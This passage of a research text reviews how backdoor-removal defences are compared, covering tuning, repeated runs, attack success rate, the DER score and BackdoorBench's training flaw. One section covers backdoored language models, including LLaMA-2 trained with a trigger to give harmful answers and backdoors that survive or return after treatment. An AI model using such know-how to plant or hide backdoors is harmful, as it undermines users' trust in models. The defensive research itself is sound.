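In their survey, Abad and colleagues also found uneven tuning across the field, as Song and colleagues note. Experimenters can avoid this by fixing a few rules before they look at any results.

Every method gets the same number of settings to try, say 20, including its published defaults. Goel and colleagues tried 50 settings for SSD, 8 for Scrub and one for each of the other methods, which they judged to have no crucial settings of their own. Even if all 50 settings were equally good, the best of 50 noisy results would score higher than a single result. A method with a built-in search, like Potion, can use it, but each setting it tries counts as a trial.

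**Equal information.** In an access table, the experimenter chooses every method's settings and stopping point by the same rule, using only data that the defender has. For poison-using methods, this data can include the flagged pictures. For clean-only methods, the choice has to rely on accuracy on held-out clean pictures, a fixed schedule, or settings chosen on a different attack. Schoepf and colleagues used the last option, keeping Potion's settings from the CIFAR tests when they moved to a vision transformer, larger pictures and two other kinds of trigger. A study can still print the result with the best test ASR in a second column, labelled as an upper limit. Reporting both results takes little extra work if the experimenter saves the intermediate models, and Xu and colleagues needed no new training to apply the blind rule to ANP.

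A comparison should report failed runs as failures. Aramandla entered explosions as 0% accuracy and 100% ASR. These are codes, not measurements, since a broken model that always answers "airplane" would have an accuracy of 10%. Averaging them with real results is misleading. With 1,000 clean pictures at the 10% poison ratio, I-BAU's four results average 21% accuracy and 76% ASR, but no model behaved like that. Three runs exploded, and the fourth had an accuracy of 85.40% and an ASR of 3.53%. Reporting that three of four runs failed, and then giving the fourth result, is shorter and more accurate. If a method uses up its trials without producing a working model, the table should still include the failure.

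Run times should be compared on the same hardware and should include tuning. Goel and colleagues report 1.80 minutes for SSD and 49.93 minutes for retraining. Schoepf and colleagues, using a newer graphics card, report 4.42 seconds for SSD and 141.10 seconds for retraining. The absolute times differ by a factor of more than 20, but retraining takes about 30 times as long as SSD in both studies. Tuning can reverse this advantage, since fifty separate runs of SSD at 1.80 minutes each would take 90 minutes, almost twice as long as retraining once. Potion computes the importance values only once, so it took 11.29 seconds including its search.

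Timing must also end at a point that a defender could recognise. Zeng and colleagues timed each method until its ASR fell below 20%. I-BAU took 7.84 seconds, or one round, to reach that point on the traffic-sign dataset. Their accuracy and ASR figures for that dataset come from 100 rounds, which would take about 13 minutes at the same speed.

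## Choosing attacks, models and repeated runs

Even with matched samples and equal tuning, a ranking of removal methods holds only for the victim models used to produce it. The experimenter chooses the dataset, network, trigger and poison ratio for those models, and decides how many times to repeat the whole procedure.

### What researchers usually test

Abad and colleagues took almost all of their 183 papers from nine leading security and AI conferences and recorded how each one tested its defence. Over 73% of the defences were tested on CIFAR-10 or MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of handwritten digits. Only about 20% were tested on ImageNet-1K, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Abad and colleagues later conclude that 73% use *only* the two small datasets. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that most defences are tested on three datasets, so the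 first, weaker claim is safer.

The most common attacks are BadNets and the blended trigger, and clean-label attacks are rare. About 58% of the papers consider an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack to evade it. Most of the networks tested are ResNets, so a method may depend on features of that family without anyone noticing.

Many papers also leave out basic measurements. About 65% of papers at AI conferences report ASR and 48% report clean accuracy, while at security conferences 80% report ASR and 39% report clean accuracy. Some of these gaps are reasonable, since a paper about detecting poisoned samples may have no treated model to measure. Only about 5% of papers report running time.

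### Leaders that fail on another dataset

Abad and colleagues then ran their own tests of 15 defences against five attacks, using four networks, three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K) and poison ratios of 0%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The 2,798 successful runs took more than 170 days of computing, or about an hour and a half each.

The table shows clean accuracy followed by attack success rate (ASR), both in per cent, for two of the defences, averaged over attacks and networks. META-SIFT is a method for picking a clean subset out of poisoned data.

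| Dataset | Defence | 0% poison | 0.5% | 1% | 5% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | NAD | 68.3 / 0.6 | 65.1 / 32.0 | 64.5 / 33.2 | 61.8 / 20.5 | 62.1 / 25.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | META-SIFT | 12.6 / 0.4 | 12.6 / 8.3 | 12.3 / 22.7 | 12.2 / 47.5 | 9.1 / 68.3 |
| ImageNet-1K | NAD | 0.1 / 50.0 | 0.1 / 42.9 | 0.1 / 50.0 | 0.1 / 50.0 | 0.1 / 50.0 |
| ImageNet-1K | META-SIFT | 70.9 / 0.1 | 71.0 / 0.1 | 70.8 / 0.2 | 71.1 / 0.5 | 70.8 / 1.4 |

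NAD had the best overall results on CIFAR-100 but destroyed every model on ImageNet-1K. META-SIFT did the opposite.

NAD's ASR on ImageNet-1K is 50% even at a poison ratio of 0%, where there is no backdoor, so the figure doesn't mean that NAD removed half of each backdoor. A model that gives the same answer to every picture has an accuracy of 0.1% on 1,000 classes, and its ASR is 100% if that answer is the target class and 0% otherwise. An average ASR of 42.9% would fit seven such models, three of which always answer with the target class.

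Default settings probably caused some of these failures. Abad and colleagues ran every defence with the settings in its published code. They consider this the only fair choice, but accept that it probably made several defences look worse than they are. META-SIFT reached 12.6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without any poison, which looks more like a settings problem than a limit of the method. The experiment is therefore better evidence that default settings don't carry over between datasets than that the methods can't.

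The researchers also scored how much each defence's ASR varied across datasets. I-BAU was among the most consistent, but its accuracy on ImageNet-1K was only about 2%. A model that no longer works can have a consistently low ASR, so consistency is only worth measuring among models that are still accurate.

How well a defence works also depends on the network. On CIFAR-100, a defence called Trap and Replace left an ASR of about 7% on DenseNet-121, a convolutional network, but about 51% on a vision transformer.

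### Checking that the attack worked

Some of the attacks in this study were weak even before any defence. On ImageNet-1K, two of the five had an average ASR below 2%. On CIFAR-100, the blended trigger averaged 99.46% on the vision transformer but only 37% to 51% on the other networks. A defence that leaves an ASR of 30% on a victim model that started at 37% has had little effect.

A comparison should report the victim's attack success rate (ASR) for every cell and exclude victims below a fixed minimum. For some of their measurements, Xu and colleagues require an ASR of at least 90% before treatment.

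Clean-label attacks also limit the choice of poison ratio. They alter only pictures that already belong to the target class, which makes up 10% of CIFAR-10, 1% of CIFAR-100 and about 0.1% of ImageNet-1K. They therefore cannot reach a 5% ratio on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-1K.

### What BackdoorBench fixes and what it leaves open

BackdoorBench supplies shared code for every stage from preparing data to measuring results. Its main grid combines 12 attacks, 16 defences, five poison ratios from 0.1% to 10%, four networks and four datasets. These give 15,360 possible combinations, and Wu and colleagues report results for 11,492 of them. Anyone can download the poisoned data and victim models, and so test a new method on the same models used to test earlier methods.

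The benchmark doesn't give every defence the same inputs. Xu and colleagues note that each leaderboard cell comes from a single seed, so the benchmark doesn't show how many repeats are needed either. A mistake in shared code can also affect everyone who uses it, as happened with a fault in the learning-rate schedule of three attacks.

Backdoors made with the same attack on the same dataset can differ in how hard they are to remove. Xu and colleagues applied plain fine-tuning, with the same settings, to two groups of CIFAR-10 models backdoored with BadNets. Fine-tuning removed the backdoor from all 11 models produced by BackdoorBench's pipeline but from only one of the eight produced by their own. The two groups differed in poison ratio (10% and 5%) and training, and slightly in network architecture.

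Wu and colleagues found another such difference. In their BadNets runs, the network learned the poisoned pictures more slowly than the clean ones, whereas Li and colleagues found the reverse for every attack they tried. Wu and colleagues suspect that their patch was too small to withstand the random changes that training makes to each picture. This matters for ABL because its isolation step depends on poison being easy to learn. A paper should therefore specify the trigger's size, position and strength, and the training recipe.

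Some cells in a grid have to stay empty because the method doesn't apply to the model. ANP, for example, relies on batch normalisation layers, which vision transformers usually lack. A table should mark these cells differently from failed runs.

### Varying the poison ratio and the identification rate

More poison doesn't always make a backdoor harder to remove. Wu and colleagues saw the ASR remaining after fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse rise with the poison ratio at first and then fall sharply. To find out why, they examined fine-tuning against a clean-label attack. At a 5% ratio, the victim model classified 99% of the fine-tuning pictures correctly before fine-tuning, so training on them changed it little. At 10%, it classified only 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed it much more. None of these four methods uses an unlearning set, so even a comparison of clean-only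 methods needs more than one poison ratio.

For methods with their own detector, the ratio also changes how much poison they find. Of the 500 pictures ABL isolated at each ratio against the same attack, none were poisoned at 5% and all were poisoned at 10%. A synthetic comparison that assumes 80% at both ratios would not show this difference.

In a synthetic comparison, the ratio and the rate together determine how many poisoned pictures a method knows and how many remain hidden. Changing either setting changes both numbers. In Aramandla's tests at the 80% rate, for example, moving from a 10% ratio to 1% cut both to a tenth. Extra cells can hold one of the two numbers constant:

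| Poison ratio on CIFAR-10 | Recall | Known | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 98% | 4,900 | 100 |
| 1% | 80% | 400 | 100 |
| 10% | 2% | 100 | 4,900 |
| 1% | 20% | 100 | 400 |

The first two rows have the same number of missed pictures, and the last two have the same number of known ones. If a method works in the first row but fails in the second, the number of missed pictures can't be the reason. The method may have too few known pictures, or the victim may be harder to treat. A run with perfect identification at each ratio helps separate these explanations.

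A reasonable minimum is two poison ratios that differ by a factor of ten, with at least three identification rates at each. Methods that use only trusted clean data need one run per ratio, because the identification rate doesn't affect them.

### What one repeat should contain

Chance enters a synthetic comparison at four points:

1. The experimenter draws the pictures to poison.
2. Training starts from random weights and takes the pictures in random order.
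3. The experimenter draws the unlearning set.
4. The removal method makes random choices of its own.

A complete repeat re-runs the poisoning, the training, the synthesis of the unlearning set and the defences. Within one repeat, every method gets the same victim model and the same unlearning set. Xu and colleagues also re-run the poisoning, training and defences each time, but their methods need no synthetic unlearning set.

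Wu and colleagues report that an attack's success often varies a lot between repeats with new random selections of pictures to poison, which is easy to overlook. When they compared random selection with three deliberate ways of choosing the pictures, the selection method clearly mattered at a 1% poison ratio and much less at 10%. Comparisons at low poison ratios therefore need more repeats.

Abad and colleagues ran each defence ten times against BadNets on CIFAR-100 at a 0.5% ratio. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but the ASR fluctuated strongly for more than half of them, so stable accuracy does not imply a stable ASR.

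Repeating only the removal step is cheap, but it gives a false impression of precision. Let $\sigma_V$ be the standard deviation that comes from the victim (poison draw and training), $\sigma_U$ the part from the unlearning set and $\sigma_R$ the part from the removal run. With $n_V$ victims, $n_U$ unlearning sets and $n_R$ removal runs in total, divided evenly, the average result has a standard error of

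$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_V^2}{n_V} + \frac{\sigma_U^2}{n_U} + \frac{\sigma_R^2}{n_R}}$$

Suppose the three standard deviations are 3, 2 and 2 points. Nine removal runs on one victim with one unlearning set give a standard error of 3.7 points. Calculating the error from the spread among those runs would give only 0.7 points, because they all share the same victim and set, so the spread leaves out variation from either. Nine complete repeats reduce the actual standard error to 1.4 points.

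BackdoorBench's ready-made victims save training compute, but using a single downloaded victim per cell also leaves out the first two sources of chance. Training new victims takes less compute than it may seem, because all the methods in a comparison share them.

### Telling two methods apart

Each result in Aramandla's tables and BackdoorBench's leaderboard comes from a single run. Goel et al. and Qi et al. used three runs, and Xu et al. used 11 for their main results. A single run doesn't show how much results vary between runs, so a reader can trust only differences too large for chance to explain.

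With several repeats, the experimenter subtracts one method's result from the other's within each repeat. This removes the influence of an unusually easy or hard victim, because both methods treated the same one. If the $n$ differences have mean $\bar d$ and standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for the true difference is

$$\bar d \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $t$ is 4.30 for three repeats, 2.78 for five and 2.23 for 11. If the interval excludes zero, the methods differ. With $s$ = 3 points, the interval extends 7.5 points to either side for three repeats, 3.7 for five and 2.0 for 11.

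For example, suppose method A leaves a higher ASR than method B by 4, 7 and 1 points in three repeats. The mean difference is 4 points, but the interval runs from −3.5 to 11.5, so the experiment doesn't show which method is better. If two more repeats give differences of 9 and 4 points, the mean is 5 and the interval runs from 1.2 to 8.8, which favors method B. But the experimenter should fix the number of repeats in advance, because adding runs until the interval excludes zero makes false findings more likely.

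This calculation works poorly when a method either removes a backdoor almost completely or leaves it almost intact, as often happens. Counting successes works better in such cases. If two methods were equally good, each would have a 50% chance of being the successful one in any repeat where only one succeeds. The same method would win three such repeats in a row 25% of the time, so three repeats cannot show which method is better. It would win six in a row about 3% of the time.

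Comparing many methods can also produce false differences by chance. If eight methods were equally good, about one of their 28 pairs would still seem to differ at the 5% level. Xu and colleagues use the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the reported differences to 5%. Pairs that don't differ significantly after the correction should be shown as ties, even if one method's average is lower.

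Repeated runs don't measure how a method performs on attacks outside the experiment. The ranking of ABL and SSD reversed between Aramandla's checkerboard and patch triggers, so ten more runs with only one of the triggers would have made the wrong general conclusion look more certain. When results vary more between attacks than between repeats, testing a new attack is more useful than another repeat.

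### Whether rankings carry over to language models

Abad and colleagues tested only image classifiers. The studies of language models use different methods, attacks and measures, so they can't show whether a ranking of methods on image classifiers also holds for text. They can still show which parts of the set-up matter for language models.

*Evaluating Backdoor Defense Techniques for Large Language Models* (Telek, 2024), another Cambridge master's thesis, has the design most similar to the nine-cell one. Telek fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a chat model trained to refuse harmful requests, on data that paired a trigger with harmful answers. Telek then simulated 36 detectors by separately varying the share of poisoned examples flagged (recall) and the share of clean examples left unflagged. Testing these detectors with three triggers, three poison ratios and four versions of unlearning gave 1,296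 combinations.

The model learned from unflagged examples and unlearned flagged ones in the same pass through the data, so the experiment tests how to prevent a backdoor rather than how to remove one. Unlimited gradient ascent made the model repeat a rare word fragment, so three versions stop raising the loss on a flagged example once it reaches a threshold. When both detection rates were at least 75%, thresholds of 1.0 and 1.5 gave an ASR of zero for every trigger and ratio. A threshold of 0.5 left average ASRs between 29% and 70%, depending on the ratio.

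These detectors could be very imprecise. At the 1% ratio, 61 of the 6,099 training examples were poisoned. With both rates at 75%, the simulated detector flagged about 46 poisoned examples and 1,510 clean ones, a precision of 3%. The limit on the loss probably explains why so many false alarms did little harm. But only about 15 poisoned examples escaped detection, which may have been too few to create a backdoor anyway. Deleting the flagged examples and training on the rest would show whether unlearning was needed.

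Telek prints a standard deviation beside each average, but this measures the spread across detectors and triggers, not how repeatable a result is. In some places on the grid, a better detector led to a worse outcome. Telek attributes this to the random choice of which examples to mislabel, which could be tested by repeating the runs a few times with new random choices.

The way an attacker trains a backdoor also affects detection. Yan, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, tested three methods for detecting backdoored models on RoBERTa-base, a small text classifier. They trained each backdoor in three ways:

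- Moderate training used a 3% poison ratio and stopped once the ASR reached 70%.
- Aggressive training used the same ratio, a learning rate five times as high and 200 epochs.
- Conservative training used a 0.5% ratio and half the moderate learning rate, and also stopped at 70%.

Both aggressive and conservative training made backdoors harder to detect in 12 of 18 combinations of dataset, trigger and detector. In one case, detection accuracy fell from 100% to zero. Clean accuracy differed by at most two points between the three kinds of victim model, so a reader couldn't have told them apart by that measure. Yan and colleagues explain that an aggressively trained model reacts only to the exact trigger, so a search by gradient descent has no gradient to follow. Conservative training makes the model less confident in the attacker's answer, so even the true trigger doesn't stand out.

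They didn't test removal, but training intensity could affect it too. Wu and colleagues' explanation for fine-tuning implies that a victim model that fits its clean data very closely will change less. Training victims at two intensities would add little work to a comparison.

Planting several backdoors in one language model saves computing time, but it is risky because removing one backdoor can suppress another. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied six models with up to eight backdoors each, every one triggered by three unusual words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model for 20 steps on text in which its trigger had no effect. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the backdoor that switched the output to German also suppressed the one that switched it to French. The same training without any triggers left the backdoors intact, so ordinary forgetting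 wasn't the cause. Backdoors that produced a fixed sentence mostly survived the removal of the others.

Eight backdoors in one model are therefore not eight independent tests. Bouger and colleagues hope to use this effect against unknown triggers by planting a backdoor and then removing it. But their triggers all had the same form, and they acknowledge that the model may have learned to ignore strings of odd words. When they replaced one trigger with a row of ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, although removing the emoji backdoor did weaken the French one. A comparison of methods for unknown triggers should include hidden triggers of a different form from the planted ones.

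Newer results are hard to compare with these. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut the average ASR from 95% to 1% over 12 groups of backdoored models, while a score for general usefulness fell only from 3.57 to 3.56. The method first reconstructs the trigger, then retrains the model on 512 clean prompts. Telek used different models, attacks and measures of usefulness, so we can't rank the methods by their low ASRs. A fair ranking would require testing both methods on the same backdoored models, with the same information about the trigger.

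## Measuring removal and what it costs

Most comparisons of removal methods report two numbers for each treated model, its attack success rate (ASR) and its clean accuracy. Both can mislead even when the experiment is sound. ASR can be low because the treatment ruined the model, and a change in clean accuracy can come from how the attacker trained the victim model rather than from removing the backdoor.

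### When a low ASR doesn't mean removal

Suppose a CIFAR-10 backdoor targets the airplane class, and an experimenter tests four models on the 9,000 triggered images from the other nine classes. The figures in this table are invented.

| Model | Answers "airplane" (ASR) | Answers correctly | Gives another wrong answer | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated victim | 97% | 2% | 1% | 92% |
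| Repaired | 1% | 89% | 10% | 91% |
| Still confused by the trigger | 3% | 45% | 52% | 91% |
| Always answers "frog" | 0% | 11% | 89% | 10% |

The model that always answers "frog" ranks best on ASR alone. Results like this occur in practice. When Abad and colleagues tested a defence called AIBD on CIFAR-100 at poison ratios of 0.5% and 1%, the average ASR was at most 0.1%, but clean accuracy was only about 3%.

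Clean accuracy exposes the frog model but not the confused one, which does well on ordinary pictures. The trigger no longer produces the attacker's label, but it still causes a mistake on more than half of the pictures. Corrected accuracy, the column of correct answers, exposes both models. Goel and colleagues pair it with retain accuracy:

$$\text{corrected accuracy} = P(\hat y = y \mid \text{trigger present}), \qquad \text{retain accuracy} = P(\hat y = y \mid \text{trigger absent})$$

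Here $\hat y$ is the model's answer and $y$ the true class. Clean accuracy on an ordinary test set estimates retain accuracy.

Their definition covers all triggered pictures, including those that actually show airplanes. A backdoored model gets these right by accident, so the victim in the table would score about 12% instead of 2%. Leaving out the target class, as most definitions of ASR do, avoids this. ASR, corrected accuracy and the share of other mistakes then add up to 100%. A paper needs to report both ASR and corrected accuracy unless there are just two classes, in which case no other mistakes are possible and each measure can be calculated from the other. The goal for corrected accuracy is a never-poisoned model's score, not 100%, since the trigger may hide part of the picture.

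The same problem arises with language models. Suppose a backdoor makes a chat model refuse harmless requests with one fixed sentence, and the ASR counts exact copies of that sentence. If the treated model still refuses but in slightly different words, its ASR is zero even though the user gets no help. A better test checks whether the model answers requests equally well with and without the trigger.

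A minimum accuracy requirement is a simpler safeguard. Xu and colleagues count a removal as successful only if the ASR is at most 5% and clean accuracy is within 20 points of the victim model's. An earlier version of their code for Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) produced models with 10% clean accuracy, which counted as successes under the ASR limit alone. In later experiments, the accuracy requirement disqualified 48 runs of another pruning method, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, and 14 runs of Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL).

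A 20-point limit on accuracy loss excludes ruined models but allows repairs that lose a lot of accuracy, such as a fall from 92% to 73%. It is also too loose on hard datasets, where a model with 5% accuracy would qualify if the victim's accuracy is 25%. Requiring a fixed share of the victim's accuracy, such as 90%, works on both easy and hard datasets.

Even a model that passes all these tests may not be permanently free of its backdoor. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) found that models with a low ASR after removal can regain the backdoor with further training, while never-backdoored models keep a low ASR. Song and colleagues cite a second 2024 study that also found dormant backdoors after treatment. A low ASR is therefore evidence that a method has suppressed the backdoor in the model as tested, but it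 doesn't establish that the backdoor is gone.

### Combining removal and cost in one score

The defense effectiveness rating (DER), which BackdoorBench uses, combines the two usual measures:

$$\text{DER} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\max(0, \Delta\text{ASR}) - \max(0, \Delta\text{accuracy}) + 1\right]$$

Both $\Delta$ terms are the drops after treatment, written as fractions. A method that changes nothing scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores close to 1. When Aramandla used Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) on a patch backdoor, the ASR fell by 92.58 points and clean accuracy by 4.57 points, so the DER is ½(0.9258 − 0.0457 + 1) = 0.940.

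The DER gives a point of ASR and a point of accuracy equal weight, so it can favor a treatment that ruins the model. The frog model scores 0.575 because it lowers the ASR by 97 points and clean accuracy by 82. That is higher than the score for leaving the victim alone, and the same as for a treatment that lowers the ASR by 15 points without reducing accuracy. A ruined model scores even higher on a harder dataset, where the victim has less accuracy to lose. If accuracy falls from 70% to 1% with the same drop in ASR, the DER is 0.64.

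The two limits at zero, known as clipping, also hide any gain in clean accuracy. Suppose two methods lower the ASR from 97% to 2% on the same victim, but one leaves clean accuracy at 90% and the other raises it to 93%. Both score 0.975. Clipping prevents a method from making up for a working backdoor with extra accuracy, but an unexpected gain is worth seeing, because erasing a backdoor shouldn't normally make a model much more accurate on ordinary pictures.

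These gains are unevenly spread across the attacks. Xu and colleagues calculated the DER of five methods from BackdoorBench's published accuracies. Clipping hid a gain in 13 of the 15 results for WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware, but in none of the 25 results for five attacks whose victim models were in good condition.

### What a method costs a model without a backdoor

To find the source of such gains, Xu and colleagues also ran each method on a twin of the victim, which they trained with the same random seed but never poisoned. They call the twin's loss of accuracy the tare, after the weight of an empty container that a scale subtracts.

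BackdoorBench doesn't accept a poison ratio of zero, so the twins' training data contained ten poisoned images out of 50,000. The researchers used a twin only if its ASR was below 5% before treatment. With the blended trigger, ten poisoned images produced an ASR of 11% to 16%, so the researchers had to use only one. Training some twins without any poison changed the tare by at most 0.35 points.

Let $A_v$ and $A_v'$ be the victim's clean accuracy before and after treatment, and $A_t$ and $A_t'$ the twin's. Then

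$$\text{reported cost} = A_v - A_v', \qquad \text{tare} = A_t - A_t'$$

The table gives both for a BadNets attack on 10% of CIFAR-10, averaged over up to 11 complete repeats. The last column, $A_t' - A_v'$, shows how far the treated victim trails the treated twin. All figures are in points. Like I-BAU, SAU (Shared Adversarial Unlearning) uses adversarially altered pictures.

| Method | Reported cost | Tare | Treated victim's deficit |
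|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 1.01 | 0.13 | 2.94 |
| NAD | 2.10 | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| Fine-pruning | −0.22 | 1.05 | 0.80 |
| Neural Cleanse | 1.53 | 1.31 | 2.28 |
| SAU | 1.39 | 2.70 | 0.76 |
| ANP | 6.50 | 2.49 | 6.07 |
| I-BAU | 3.85 | 5.70 | 0.21 |
| ABL | 9.4 | 33.2 | −21.8 |

Fine-pruning lowers the accuracy of a model without a backdoor by about a point, although it seems to leave the backdoored model's accuracy unchanged or even slightly higher. SAU and I-BAU also reduce accuracy more in the model without a backdoor than in the backdoored one. ANP would reduce the accuracy of the model without a backdoor more if its pruning threshold didn't depend on the attack success rate (ASR) on the test set.

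A method can lower the twin's accuracy more than the victim's because the twin starts higher. Before treatment, the twins' average accuracy was 93.7% and the victims' was 91.6%. I-BAU reduced both to about 88%, so the twins lost more. Fine-tuning barely changed the twins' accuracy and lowered the victims' to 90.6%.

Subtracting the tare from the reported cost gives an estimate of the cost of removing the backdoor, but it leaves out any gap between the models before treatment. Averaged over the seven methods other than ABL, the reported cost is 2.34 points and the tare is 1.98, which leaves 0.36 points, with a 95% interval that includes zero. Comparing the treated models directly gives 2.42 points. The estimates differ by 2.06 points, which is the gap between the models before treatment.

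To choose between them, we would need to know how much of that initial gap a successful removal should close. Xu and colleagues tried to find out by lowering the accuracy of clean models in two ways, but these gave estimates with opposite signs. They therefore print the tare beside the reported accuracy loss and don't correct either number. This seems right, and a paper that prints all four accuracies lets readers calculate both estimates.

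### A training schedule that never slows down

The gains on WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware come from how BackdoorBench trains its victim models. Most of its attacks train for 100 epochs and gradually reduce the learning rate, so the network learns quickly at first and settles at the end. These three attacks use a schedule that reduces the learning rate only at fixed epochs, starting at epoch 100, when training is already over. The original code for the attacks used the same schedule in runs of 600 to 1,000 epochs. BackdoorBench shortened the runs but kept the schedule, so the learning rate never falls.

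The models attacked this way are therefore undertrained. Fine-tuning trains them further, which raises their accuracy whether or not they contain a backdoor. Xu and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping only the schedules of WaNet and BadNets, with 11 repeats of each combination. The table shows the twins' accuracy before treatment and the tare of three methods, in points.

| Attack | Learning rate | Twin's accuracy | Fine-tuning | Fine-pruning | NAD | Average tare |
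|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | Never falls (original) | 91.50% | −1.99 | −1.68 | −1.85 | −1.84 |
| WaNet | Falls (swapped) | 94.18% | +0.51 | +0.86 | +0.99 | +0.78 |
| BadNets | Falls (original) | 93.71% | +0.13 | +1.05 | +0.33 | +0.50 |
| BadNets | Never falls (swapped) | 91.09% | −2.29 | −1.95 | −2.00 | −2.08 |

The sign of the tare followed the schedule rather than the attack in 131 of 132 runs. The twins have no working backdoor, so removal can't explain the gains.

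The table also shows why the sign changes. Subtracting each tare from the twin's starting accuracy shows that the fine-tuned twins ended between 93.4% and 93.7% in all four rows, although they started up to three points apart. If a method brings every model to about the same level $L$, its cost is simply

$$\text{cost} = A_{\text{before}} - L$$

With $L$ at 93.5%, fine-tuning must appear to improve any model that starts below that level. This rule doesn't hold for I-BAU, which has no such level, or on another architecture, VGG19-BN, where the fine-tuned twins stayed 1.72 points apart.

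The schedule also affects removal itself. Fine-tuning, fine-pruning and NAD removed the BadNets backdoor in all 33 runs when the learning rate fell, but in only 15 of 33 when it didn't. With WaNet's original schedule, three of the 11 victim models had ASRs between 37% and 75% before any treatment, although their clean accuracy looked normal. With the corrected schedule, all 11 attacks worked.

Fine-tuning does help someone who receives an undertrained model, but the gain should not be credited to the removal method. Xu and colleagues read 48 papers that propose defences and cite BackdoorBench, and found two whose claims of removal without loss of accuracy depend on these undertrained victims. TSBD reported an average accuracy of 91.70% after treatment, compared with 91.34% for the untreated victims, and CGD reported a 3.4% improvement on WaNet. On never-poisoned WaNet twins with the original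 schedule, TSBD raised accuracy by 1.11 points and CGD by 2.43. With the corrected schedule, TSBD lowered it by 2.59 points and CGD by 0.41.

### Which rankings the starting point can change

An undertrained victim doesn't distort a ranking of methods by accuracy loss within one attack, because every method starts from the same model. If two methods leave the victim with accuracies $A_1'$ and $A_2'$, the difference between their costs is

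$$(A_v - A_1') - (A_v - A_2') = A_2' - A_1'$$

The starting accuracy cancels out when methods are compared by DER. When Xu and colleagues recalculated the DER with a healthy twin's accuracy as the starting point, none of the 28 pairs of methods changed order. Retraining the WaNet victims with the corrected schedule changed the DER order of three of the 28 pairs, but chance could explain all three differences.

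The starting point matters when results are averaged over several attacks, or when a method is claimed to improve on the untreated model. A method tested mainly on WaNet, BPP and Input-Aware will appear to damage the model less than one tested mainly on BadNets.

The tare can affect a different decision, whether to treat a model that may not have a backdoor at all. If the probability of a backdoor is $p$, the expected cost is

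$$(1-p)\cdot\text{tare} + p\cdot\text{reported cost}$$

For a model that certainly has the BadNets backdoor, the expected loss is 2.32 points lower with fine-pruning than with NAD. For a downloaded model with a 10% chance of having it, the expected loss is 0.92 points with fine-pruning and 0.51 with NAD. The order reverses at a probability of about 24%. Xu and colleagues found four such reversals among the 28 pairs for BadNets, but none for WaNet or the blended trigger that remained significant after correction for multiple tests. They ran this analysis only after their planned ranking test had failed, so the reversals are weak evidence about other attacks.

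A comparison that already repeats the victims' training needs one twin per repeat, which all the methods can share. Reusing a few clean models trained with the same recipe but different seeds takes less training. This changed the result by 0.12 to 0.68 points on average for fine-tuning, NAD, fine-pruning and SAU. It changed the result by 1.58 to 6.79 points for Neural Cleanse, I-BAU, ANP and ABL, because their effect on clean models varies so much from seed to seed.

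### Unlearning when there is no poison

ABL ruined 41 of the 50 twins on which Xu and colleagues tested it. A likely reason is that its unlearning set contained almost no poison. ABL normally isolates 500 CIFAR-10 pictures, but the twins' training data contained at most ten poisoned ones, so precision was at most 2%. Gradient ascent was therefore applied almost entirely to clean pictures that the model had learned well.

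Xu and colleagues also note that ABL unlearns clean data when there is nothing to isolate. But they didn't vary the isolated set, so the explanation is still an inference. It fits both the prediction that false alarms under gradient ascent mainly damage clean accuracy and ABL's much smaller loss of 9.4 points on the BadNets victims, where there was plenty of poison to isolate.

Abad and colleagues got a different result on CIFAR-100. With no poison in the data, ABL kept an average clean accuracy of 79.9%, the second highest of the 13 defences they tested, so unlearning clean pictures doesn't always destroy accuracy. ABL's accuracy fell to 17.9% as the poison ratio rose to 20%. The two studies used different code, settings and datasets, any of which could explain the difference. Running ABL on a twin with an empty unlearning set, with 500 random clean pictures and with its own isolated set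 would show whether the unlearned pictures cause the loss of accuracy.

A comparison with a synthetic unlearning set has a related problem, because the twin has no poisoned pictures to put in it. An experimenter could use the unaltered originals instead, but then every picture in the set would be a false alarm, and the tare of ABL or Selective Synaptic Dampening would measure how the method performs with a completely wrong set. Fine-tuning and ANP would still get their usual clean pictures, so putting all these tares in one column would be unfair to the methods that use an unlearning set.

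Running a detector on the twin and unlearning whatever it flags is more realistic. If the detector flags nothing, the method leaves the model unchanged. Xu and colleagues treat Neural Cleanse this way, since it repairs a model only if it first detects a backdoor. It raised a false alarm on five of the 11 BadNets twins, and the repair then lowered accuracy by 2.71 points on average. Reporting the false-alarm rate and the accuracy lost per false alarm is more informative than averaging those losses with the zeros from the unflagged twins.

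### Damage to a single class

Overall accuracy can also stay the same while a model gets much worse at recognising one class. Song and colleagues used D3, which pushes a model's parameters away from their backdoored values, to repair a CIFAR-100 model with an Input-Aware backdoor. The ASR fell to 0.05% and overall accuracy rose by 0.72 points, but accuracy on the worst-affected class fell by 24 to 26 points in each of three repetitions.

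Let $R_c$ be the change in accuracy for class $c$, and $w_c$ the share of test pictures in that class. The overall change is the weighted average

$$\Delta A = \sum_{c=1}^{C} w_c R_c$$

If all $C$ classes are the same size, every $w_c$ equals $1/C$. When one class loses $\delta$ points and the others don't change,

$$\Delta A = -\frac{\delta}{C}$$

A 25-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers overall accuracy by 2.5 points on CIFAR-10, 0.25 on CIFAR-100 and 0.025 on ImageNet-1K. When classes differ in size, damage to a rare class is even harder to see.

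Gains in other classes can hide the rest of the loss. An overall rise of 0.72 points on CIFAR-100 means that the changes in the 100 classes add up to +72 points. If one class lost 25 points, the other 99 must have gained 97 in total, an average of about one point each.

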